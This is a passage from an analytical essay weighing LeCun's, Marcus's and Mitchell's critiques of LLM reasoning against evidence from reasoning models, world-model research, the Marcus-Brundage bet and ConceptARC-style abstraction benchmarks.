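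Other studies question whether errors are spread evenly over the tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that they gather in a small number of key tokens, such as those where the model picks a method or a number, while most tokens carry almost no risk. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the answer has no errors 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. This weakens LeCun's argument but doesn't refute it, because if longer answers contain proportionally more key tokens, the chance of an error-free answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

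Some research supports LeCun. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, misjudged the probability of long sentences by more than a steady build-up of token errors would predict. This finding concerns probabilities in small, old models that were not trained to correct themselves. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states LeCun's worry in nearly his own terms, saying that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of the reasoning. The error does not always have to spread, because a model that cannot delete a line can still write that the line is wrong.

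*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) is a theoretical study of how well a model that can see only its most recent output generates artificial languages with a nested structure. The model's text differs from the true language, but a small amount of memory for reasoning is enough for it to reproduce the language exactly. In this setting, at least, the errors come from the model's limited memory rather than from generating text in one direction.

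### What LeCun said after o1

In his first public comments after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, LeCun barely took the model into account. That October, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024) quoted him as saying that LLMs turn an input into an output in a fixed number of computational steps, while reasoning takes a variable number depending on the problem. o1-preview still did a fixed amount of computation per token, but it wrote more tokens for harder questions, so the total varied with difficulty. The fixed number of steps had been his most specific objection to LLMs as reasoners, and reasoning models overcame it without the redesign he had predicted.

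In January 2025, LeCun expected more advanced systems to replace current LLMs within three to five years, or between January 2028 and January 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025).

He also kept using the formula. On 10 September 2025, a year after o1-preview, he gave a seminar at New York University with a slide that again called autoregressive LLMs doomed and said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. The slide now included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He had made that concession aloud in 2024, and adding it to the slide was an improvement. But his conclusion was the same, even though eight months of public work on R1 had given him reason to question whether errors are independent.

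The formula is less prominent in his statements from 2026. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation for the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what LLMs lack, particularly for science. LeCun names three limitations: nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, LLMs have no model of how actions change the world, and training them on experts' answers to every possible question would cost too much. He does not list compounding errors, though he does not seem to have withdrawn that argument.

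In the same conversation he came close to putting reasoning systems in a separate category. He said that there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that some systems which "are no longer pure LLMs" do search, by generating many candidate sequences and having a separate network pick the best. Some systems do work this way, perhaps including whatever selected o3-preview's answers from 1,024 attempts, but R1 reaches o1's level by writing a single chain of thought, with no separate network to judge it. R1 is therefore either a pure LLM that reasons well or a system that searches in a way his definition doesn't cover.

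LeCun addressed chains of thought more directly in an interview after he founded his company, AMI Labs. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* calling them a "very, very inefficient way" of forcing systems that predict tokens to do something like reasoning. In his view, real reasoning is a search through an internal model of the world, trying out actions in imagination. He had made much the same argument to Fridman before o1, saying that generating many answers and selecting the best was "horribly inefficient" and that it would be better to refine one answer gradually in a space of abstract ideas.

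The complaint about efficiency was a fair criticism of o3-preview, but a method can get cheaper without changing. If LeCun is right, a system he designs should eventually solve the same problems with far less computation.

### From "not good at math" to the exception for math

LeCun's position on mathematics changed most. A slide in the March 2024 lecture listed "Reasoning, planning, math" and using tools such as calculators and search engines among the things autoregressive LLMs are not good for. In the interview with Gamble, he named coding and mathematics as the two domains where language models work. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that predicting the next token excels at tasks such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

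LeCun drew the contrast behind this exception before o1. He wrote in his 2024 slides that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data, which consist of separate symbols from a fixed list. He told Fridman that month that a network can give every possible next word a probability because a dictionary is finite, but that nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. His design for avoiding the problem goes back at least to his position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). In August of that year, yschoe (2022), in *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* summarised the proposal as a non-generative architecture for predicting how the world will change.

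In 2024, however, LeCun used the contrast between discrete and continuous data to explain why models could not learn from video by predicting pixels. He still counted mathematics among the weaknesses of LLMs, even though it is discrete. He began using the contrast to explain why LLMs do well at mathematics only after they had started to succeed at it.

He has also explained the exception in more than one way. He told Gamble that reasoning in code and mathematics consists of manipulating symbols, and he said in Seoul that their sequences are predictable. In *Daedalus* he pointed out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can train a model without asking people to rate its answers. If LLMs do well in these subjects because a computer can check the results, they should keep improving wherever that is possible, including with robots trained in simulation, whereas if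 they do well because the reasoning is symbolic, progress should stop at the edge of formal subjects. The evidence from reinforcement learning favours the first explanation, since DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on plenty of symbolic text and still did badly on the AIME until DeepSeek trained it on problems with checkable answers.

### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative begins with a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. He doesn't want it to predict every detail. In his example, anyone can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction, and a network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame will waste computation trying to predict the direction.

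His proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). During training it works as follows.

1. An encoder network turns the present observation, such as a piece of video, into a list of numbers that serves as an abstract description of it.
2. An encoder does the same for the later observation.
3. A predictor network tries to work out the second description from the first, given any action taken in between.
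4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted description and the actual one.

The encoder can therefore drop details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet. But it could also drop everything and give every video the same description. Predictions would then always be right but useless, which researchers call collapse. LeCun's preferred remedy adds terms to the training objective that force descriptions to differ between videos and keep the numbers in each description from carrying the same information.

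The system then plans by optimisation. It starts from the present state, imagines a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict where they lead, and scores the result by its distance from the goal, with penalties for breaking safety rules. It then adjusts the actions to improve the score. Because the descriptions are continuous numbers, the system can calculate which small change would help most. This is impossible with words, since there is nothing halfway between "left" and "right". LeCun says planning this way is more efficient than generating and selecting text.

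LeCun told Fridman that long-range planning will require AI systems to plan at several levels, and that nobody yet knows how to train a system to learn those levels. A person traveling from New York to Paris, for example, decides first to get to the airport, then to find a taxi, and only then to stand up from the chair. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces the passage.

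His group's results so far are on a smaller scale. According to PPC Land's account of the 2025 seminar, the error of V-JEPA, a version trained on video, jumps when an object in a clip does something physically impossible. This suggests the network has learned some regularities of physics without anyone labelling them. Another system, DINO-WM, uses a world model to plan how to manipulate objects. Neither result comes from a comparison with a language model on the same task, and both systems are far less capable than the domestic robot LeCun uses as his standard.

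LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then started AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has raised $1 billion in its first funding round. It targets industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. The demonstrations above come from LeCun's years at Meta, and in October 2026 The Korea Times still described AMI as developing its world models and mentioned no product or test result. The company is too young for that to count against it, but its approach has not yet been shown to work at scale.

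Others who want world models dispute his design. French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?* introduces a 2026 debate between LeCun and Eric Xing, president of the university MBZUAI. The design from Xing's team still reconstructs the original observation to check its abstract description. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 departs further from LeCun's advice by generating interactive worlds frame by frame. It makes his broad dismissal of generative video models harder to defend than it was in 2024, although a model that generates a convincing world can't necessarily plan in it.

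### The debate with Adam Brown

Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind, answered LeCun's argument in a public debate, which The Decoder reported after LeCun had announced his departure from Meta. Brown mainly argued that a simple training rule can have complex results. Evolution selects only for surviving offspring, yet it produced the human brain. Similarly, he argued, "it only predicts the next token" describes how an LLM learns but doesn't limit what it learns.

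As evidence, Brown said that models now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers who look inside the networks find pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He also saw no sign that improvement from more data and computing power was slowing.

LeCun responded with arguments about the physical world. He granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form, but argued that their method depends on a finite vocabulary and fails on continuous, noisy data such as video. He also pointed out that a child learns about gravity and solid objects in months, while no robot can clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher.

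The Olympiad result refutes the claim on LeCun's 2024 slide that LLMs are not good for mathematics, but it does not test his claim about continuous data. The lack of capable robots supports that claim but doesn't show that token prediction is the cause, since robots also need good hands, cheap hardware and training data that hardly exists. Brown's analogy with evolution answers the view that a simple rule can produce only simple behaviour. It is weaker against LeCun, because evolution trained animals in the physical world, which is where he says intelligence has to learn.

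LeCun often supports his position with an estimate of how much data a child receives, and that estimate has shrunk. In March 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old had taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as an LLM's training text. The *Highlights* post cited a source that put the figure for the optic nerve about ten times lower. By the 2025 seminar, LeCun's own estimate was 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the LLM, a ratio of about 1.2, and his slide still said that the child had seen more data. LeCun was right to correct the number, but the comparison now gives little reason to think that text is too small a source. He can still argue that the two kinds of data differ, which doesn't depend on the totals.

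### Did LeCun move the goalposts?

LeCun still argues, as he did before o1, that intelligence needs a model of the physical world learned largely from observation. He left a senior post to build an alternative to LLMs, which is good evidence that he believes this, although he now has a financial interest in them being a dead end.

His record on reasoning and mathematics is worse. He said in March 2024 that LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", and that systems able to do so would have a very different design. R1 and its successors have the same basic design as earlier LLMs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, solved more of Corrêa's planning problems than a competition-winning planning program did. LeCun now describes mathematics as a strength of LLMs, but he presents this as an implication of his theory and does not mention that he had expected otherwise.

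LeCun is right that LLMs generate one token at a time and that continuous data is harder to predict. But he also told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict this, at least for small artificial worlds, because Astra had to learn what each action does to finish the games in as few actions as it did. LeCun could reply that the games are discrete and deterministic, like code. But in Seoul he said that a system needs to predict consequences to act "in the real world or the digital world", so he can't dismiss every result from software.

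LeCun also allows his own design to recover from errors through feedback, which his formula assumes LLMs cannot do. A world model that plans ten steps ahead feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so its errors can compound too. In the interview with Fridman, his answer was to act on part of the plan and then replan. That is a good answer, but a language model does the same thing when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

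As a general argument about LLMs, the formula no longer rules out any result. LeCun has never said how large *e* is, so a smaller *e* can explain each success on a longer output. His claim about the physical world is easier to test. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that LLMs are "completely helpless" there. A model that predicts tokens would refute this if it controlled a robot that could clear the table in unfamiliar kitchens as reliably as a ten-year-old. So would a generative video model that plans better than a JEPA given the same computation and data. If autoregressive LLMs are still the leading AI systems in January 2030, his Davos forecast will have failed.

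Such a robot would probably use tokens for images and movements as well as words. LeCun has already called some systems "no longer pure LLMs" because of what developers added to them, so the test would be meaningful only if he said beforehand whether the robot's model counts as an LLM.

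## Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell: reliability and abstraction

Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell each published a response to o3 the day after OpenAI announced it. Both called its results impressive but considered them largely inconclusive. Marcus doubted that the model would be reliable on problems unlike those in the demonstration. Mitchell wondered whether it had solved the ARC puzzles by grasping the ideas behind them. Marcus has since argued his case mostly in essays and a public bet, while Mitchell has mostly run experiments.

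### Marcus's claim about unfamiliar cases

Marcus traces his main criticism back to 1998. He argues that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data much better than cases that do not. In one of his early examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0110 and 1010, which end in 0. A person who understands the rule will copy 0111 correctly, but the network tends to answer 0110, because the last digit was always 0 in training.

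Researchers can run this test on a small network because they chose every training example. LLM developers publish little about their training data, so a skeptic can attribute any success to similar examples in that data. Researchers can test Marcus's claim on an LLM only if someone says in advance which tasks count as unfamiliar.

Marcus has recommended combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods, not abandoning them. In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many, useful for some jobs but not others. Six weeks before o1-preview came out, Marcus (2024) recommended the combination again in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He also wrote that generative AI, the approach behind ChatGPT, "will soon flame out", though he did not expect it to disappear completely.

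### His reply to o3

In December, Marcus wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that the best of o3's results, its scores on ARC and FrontierMath, were "truly impressive". But he stressed that OpenAI had chosen what to show in a 25-minute demonstration, and that almost nobody outside the company had tested the model. The demonstration covered mathematics, programming and puzzles, subjects in which, he argued, a developer can generate huge numbers of practice problems in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems. He concluded that nothing in the presentation suggested that the problem he had been describing for 26 years had been "remotely solved".

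Marcus was right to be cautious about the demonstration, since the released o3 scored far below o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. He was also right to distinguish between subjects, since reinforcement learning on checkable answers works best where a program can check them. He argued less convincingly that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had been robust across most problems, but a company's choice of name is poor evidence of what a model can do.

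Marcus later complained that o3's ARC result had not replicated. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the December run, because the company never released o3-preview. But the lower scores in April came from a different model, so they were not a failed replication. Mike Knoop reported that ARC Prize could not get complete data for o3 at the high setting, even after spending over $50,000, but he was writing about ARC-AGI-2.

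In June 2025 Marcus discussed Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi in an opinion article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. He wrote that the study had all but destroyed the popular belief that LLMs and reasoning models can reason reliably. The models did collapse on larger puzzles, but his verdict is too strong because Apple's study had flaws, such as including unsolvable puzzles. Apple's paper needed the same outside scrutiny that Marcus had requested for OpenAI's demonstration.

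### The lists of failures

Marcus often supports his thesis with simple questions that a current model gets wrong. These examples go out of date quickly. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has recorded how GPT-3, GPT-4 and later models succeeded on one list of earlier failures after another. Marcus answers that the same kinds of error persist even after models get the particular examples right. These include errors in reasoning about physical objects, living things and social situations, and in keeping track of who or what is where.

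Marcus is right that fixing one example proves little, because a developer can train a model on a published question and the model may still fail on a similar one. But one wrong answer also does not show that models cannot answer a whole class of questions.

If a class of error persists, a benchmark should be able to show it. A researcher could write new questions of the same kind every year, keep them secret, and test each generation of models on them. If Marcus's answer is right, the scores would stay low. If they rose steadily, that kind of error would be getting rarer, even if someone could still find a new embarrassing example every week. Todd's record suggests that the scores would rise, but it isn't conclusive because the questions in the old lists were public.

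It can still be fair to say that a model is not generally intelligent because it lacks an ability nobody had thought to list before. Nobody has a complete definition of human intelligence, so people notice what is missing partly by watching machines fail. But this is not enough to support Marcus's claim that the failures share a cause that has not changed since 1998.

### Neurosymbolic AI and the code interpreter

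Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which Belle and Marcus define in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* as the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Symbolic reasoning follows explicit rules, as a calculator does. A neural network working alone may get a digit wrong when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers. In a neurosymbolic system, the network could recognise that the question calls for multiplication and pass the numbers to a calculator. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Marcus praised in 2024, works similarly. A language model suggests lines and points to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program deduces what follows from them.

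In July 2025 Marcus published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. The released o3 and Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could both write and run Python programs. Marcus argued that the benefits of such tools supported the neurosymbolic approach he had long recommended. In a forum discussion of the essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called this a surrender. If an LLM with a Python interpreter counted as a win for Marcus, the commenter wrote, the large AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

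A code interpreter meets the definition because Python carries out explicit rules exactly and the network decides what to run. But this makes the definition very easy to satisfy. To vindicate Marcus, the symbolic part would also have to do something the network could not do reliably alone. Researchers can check this by testing the same model with and without the tool.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested o3 on grid puzzles with and without Python. When the puzzles were given as text, Python did not help. o3's score went from 77.1% to 75.6%, and two rival models also did slightly worse with Python. When the puzzles were given as images, Python raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read the grids. So a symbolic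 tool helped o3 a great deal with images, one of its weaknesses, but did not explain its success on the text puzzles.

Two other results also count against a strong version of Marcus's thesis, in which a network needs a separate symbolic system to reason through unfamiliar problems. o3-preview apparently ran no code when it solved the ARC puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the disguised planning problems without tools. Both results are compatible with a weaker version, in which such a system makes a network more accurate and easier to check.

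Other researchers oppose neurosymbolic AI for different reasons. Scientific American reports that IBM is backing it as a path to AGI, but that LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" argument is that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. An LLM that writes its own Python partly fits both Marcus's and Sutton's views. The interpreter is symbolic, as Marcus wanted, but the model learned through training to write the programs, so nobody crafts them by hand.

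Marcus has continued to welcome such combinations. In a later post on X, he denied seeing AI laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure. He pointed to his newsletter on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM". In a paper published in the 2026 AAAI conference proceedings, he and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle still argue against the idea that scaling is all AI needs.

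Marcus has been less consistent about when scaling stopped working. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In a 2025 New York Times essay, "How to Rethink A.I.", he granted that scaling had "worked for a while" and that earlier GPT models had made impressive advances, but wrote that luck had begun to run out over the previous year. His example was Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was, in his view, only moderately better.

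### The bet with Miles Brundage

Ten days after the o3 announcement, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sets out ten tasks drawn from lists that Marcus had published earlier. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it cannot, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% confident of winning.

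A panel of judges will decide the bet after the deadline, so none of the ten tasks has an official result yet. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, if it would take modest resources, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. The bet allows some tailoring to a task, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

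| Task | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its humour and plot twists, without inventing anything | Undecided. The judges need a film whose reviews the system has not read. |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive | Undecided, but forecasters considered it almost certain by 2030. |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Undecided. The difficulty is being accurate every time. |
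| 4. Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly supported. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter, but those games are small and turn-based. |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Undecided. Software could look up every citation, but the judges would still have to find the brief persuasive. |
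| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert | Undecided. OpenAI's 2025 contest entry solved all 12 problems, but contest programs are short. |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Undecided, and largely a matter of taste. |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Undecided, and largely a matter of taste. |
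| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Undecided. The judges must assess both the discovery and how much people contributed. |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Undecided. AlphaProof wrote such proofs in 2024, but for competition problems. |

The last task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its wording and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The task is now limited to proofs that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries or only a few pages away from it. The system must still translate all 20 of the papers it is given. If it had a 95% chance with each paper, it would have a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. With a 99% chance for each, that would rise to 82%.

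Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, but three of the ten require work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so he needs at least one of those three even if AI succeeds at everything else. Early forecasts reflect this. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. Forecasters on the same page gave AI a 99% chance of managing the novel task before 2030 and a 90% chance of managing the proof task.

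The final result of the bet is therefore a poor guide to the dispute about reliability. If by the end of 2027 AI can write obituaries without made-up details, legal briefs without fake cases and long programs without bugs, but not a great novel, Marcus would win even though much of what he has said about unreliable AI would have turned out wrong. Almost no human could do the prize-level tasks either, and hardly any professional programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug.

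### How Marcus's thesis holds up

Marcus's thesis has been consistent. He argued long before o3 that neural networks need help with unfamiliar cases, and he recommended combining them with symbolic tools before the companies he criticises widely adopted such tools, so he did not invent either idea to explain away o3. He has also acknowledged some successes, including o3's scores and the earlier gains from scaling.

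He has been less open about his forecasts. In July 2024 he predicted that generative AI would soon flame out, but reasoning models arrived within weeks and kept improving for two years. His lists of failures have a similar weakness. When a model passes an old example, Marcus can supply a new one without saying how much of that class of failures remains.

Marcus was right that the demonstration could mislead people about the product and that tools help. But he was wrong if he meant that later tests had failed to reproduce o3's December score. The evidence also does not show that code interpreters explain why reasoning models are better than earlier LLMs at abstract puzzles and planning.

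It is hard to find a result that would contradict Marcus's broad thesis. Any success can be explained as falling within the training distribution, or as evidence for neurosymbolic AI if the model used a tool. His bet is much easier to falsify, because its tasks were fixed three years before the deadline. In December 2024 he had asked others to draw their "lines in the sand in advance", and he did so himself.

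Marcus would probably reject the reasoning behind his neurosymbolic argument if an opponent used it. An optimist could say that the success of capable agents vindicates scaling because they all have a large neural network at their centre. Marcus would rightly ask which part of the system was responsible for the success, and anyone who credits the code interpreter should answer the same question.

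### Mitchell's questions about o3

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell called o3's performance "quite amazing" and also said the 2024 ARC results had disappointed her. She had liked the benchmark because a solver was supposed to need only a few examples per puzzle, little computation and no special practice, but the best contest entries trained on extra puzzles, made artificial copies of each puzzle's examples, or generated huge numbers of candidate answers.

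Mitchell partly withdrew one of her criticisms. On the day of the announcement, she had written that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. In the essay, she admitted that the phrase was not a good one, because an LLM generates its chains of thought intelligently instead of trying every possibility. She thought "heuristic search" was closer.

Mitchell's main doubt was about abstraction, which she described as a way to recognise new situations using known concepts. Her example was a network DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network scored very well but played much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It seemed to have learned to respond to particular patterns of pixels without learning what a paddle was.

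Mitchell proposed finding out whether o3 had the same problem by changing individual puzzles, testing the same concepts outside ARC, studying how the system worked, and seeing whether it could explain its answers using the right abstractions. She and her colleagues had already built a benchmark for part of this.

### The ConceptARC study

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles in the ARC format that Mitchell's group had designed to be easy for people. The benchmark covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests. A solver who understands "inside" should succeed whether the container is a red square or a blue circle. In the first tests, people got 91% right and GPT-4 got 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning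 Tasks* (2023).

In the 2025 study, Beger and colleagues gave the same tests to three reasoning models: o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as rows of numbers or as images, and they could use Python in half of the main settings. They had to produce the output grid and state the rule in a sentence or two. The researchers classified each rule as intended if it used the concept that the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

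| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% | about 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested | about 7% |

The last column shows the models' scores on text with Python and people's scores on images. The human score is for first attempts, which is probably why it is lower than the 91% reported in 2023. On text, o3 did slightly better than people.

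The unintended rules are often strange. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude chose the second-smallest of the least frequent colour numbers and happened to be right. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on their order would fail if someone relabelled the colours.

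The images gave the opposite result. With images and Python, o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0% of the tests but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often found the intended rule but misread the size of the grid or put an object in the wrong place. Beger and colleagues therefore concluded that accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as text and understated it when they were given as images.

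However, the people saw coloured squares, while the models saw numbers, which have an order that colours lack. People given the numbers might also have noticed patterns in them. Beger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested this, but replied that others had used scores from the same text format as evidence of humanlike reasoning. That is a fair answer to those claims, but the comparison with people is still unequal.

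The classification also required judgement. When four researchers independently sorted 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those answers out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to about 9%, still far below o3's 27%. A stated rule might also not describe how the person or model reached the answer. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could write a matching rule after reaching its answer in some other way.

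In a small follow-up on the relabelling problem, the researchers replaced the ten numbers in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, its two runs scored 77.2% and 80.8% with numbers, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, the average fell from about 23% to about 15%. The model had apparently become used to the standard format, though some of the loss may also come from how it splits strings of punctuation into tokens. Still, it kept about four-fifths of its successes on ARC-AGI-1, far more than GPT-4 kept when Kambhampati's group renamed the blocks in its planning problems.

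### Newer tests of abstraction

Mitchell's next benchmark tests whether a model can use a rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and set five further tasks for each:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
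- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

For example, in the small puzzle where one coloured cell fills the whole grid, a person who understands the rule can immediately work backwards from a grid full of colour 8 and draw a grid with a single cell of colour 8.

Three leading commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. The five models tested passed all five further tasks on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the group wrote by hand.

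Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five more often than this calculation would predict from their own scores, because puzzles that were easy in one task tended to be easy in the others. To see whether the variety of tasks mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of one task. Most of the failures therefore came from inconsistency on the same task, and only about five percentage points came from having to use the rule in a different way.

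GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. This result fits Marcus's complaint about reliability at least as well as Mitchell's about abstraction.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed in these cases, because an answer that breaks the real rule will usually disagree with a program that follows it. The model also did each task in a fresh conversation, so it could not look back at its program.

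The most serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. Most people cannot write a Python program, and nobody knows how many would pass the other four tasks. Two or three team members tried each of the 50 new puzzles, and the team kept a puzzle if at least one of them solved it. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, so the scores do not show their best performance.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), including two of Mitchell's co-authors, extended the original benchmark by generating 1,600 new puzzles for its 16 concepts. They gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A person who has understood a puzzle's rule, such as that the top object changes colour, should be able to apply it to all ten grids.

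The models were openly available and much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so these scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would perform. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, so the puzzles themselves were not the obstacle. Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers Qwen3.5-27B computes after reading a puzzle's examples. In 73% of comparisons, these numbers were closer together for two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that needed different ones, where chance would give 50%. Grouping the puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", gave a weaker result of 64.5%.

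The model seems to form some abstractions, though not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind. The difference remained when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers. They could test this by changing the model's internal numbers and seeing whether it applied a different operation.

### Did Mitchell change the test?

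In 2023 Mitchell's group claimed that high scores on a benchmark across many variations of a concept indicated a robust understanding of that concept. Two years later o3 matched people on the same benchmark, and the group argued that accuracy can overestimate understanding. In 2026 it added five more things a model should be able to do. A critic could cite this sequence as evidence that Mitchell moved the goalposts.

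There is good evidence against the charge. The group had already complained in its 2023 paper that researchers rarely checked whether successful systems had grasped the concepts. For that paper it asked human participants to explain their rules, two years before it asked o3 to do the same. Mitchell listed her further tests the day after the o3 announcement, before she knew how o3 would do on them. The o3 study found specific shortcuts, such as rules that depended on colour numbers, which is the kind of evidence a critic needs before dropping a test that a machine has passed.

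Mitchell also acknowledged some of what had changed. She praised o3's scores, said the success of the 2024 contest methods had surprised her, and corrected her own phrase about brute force. But neither the essay nor the 2025 study says plainly that the 2023 claim about high scores was too strong, although the distinction between performance and competence applies to that claim as much as to ARC Prize's.

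In a footnote to her essay, Mitchell made the doubtful claim that "model" was a misnomer for o3, because it was a system that included a language model. OpenAI's researchers had said that o3 was a single language model, and later evidence favours them. Her argument does not depend on this claim, since a single language model can use shortcuts too.

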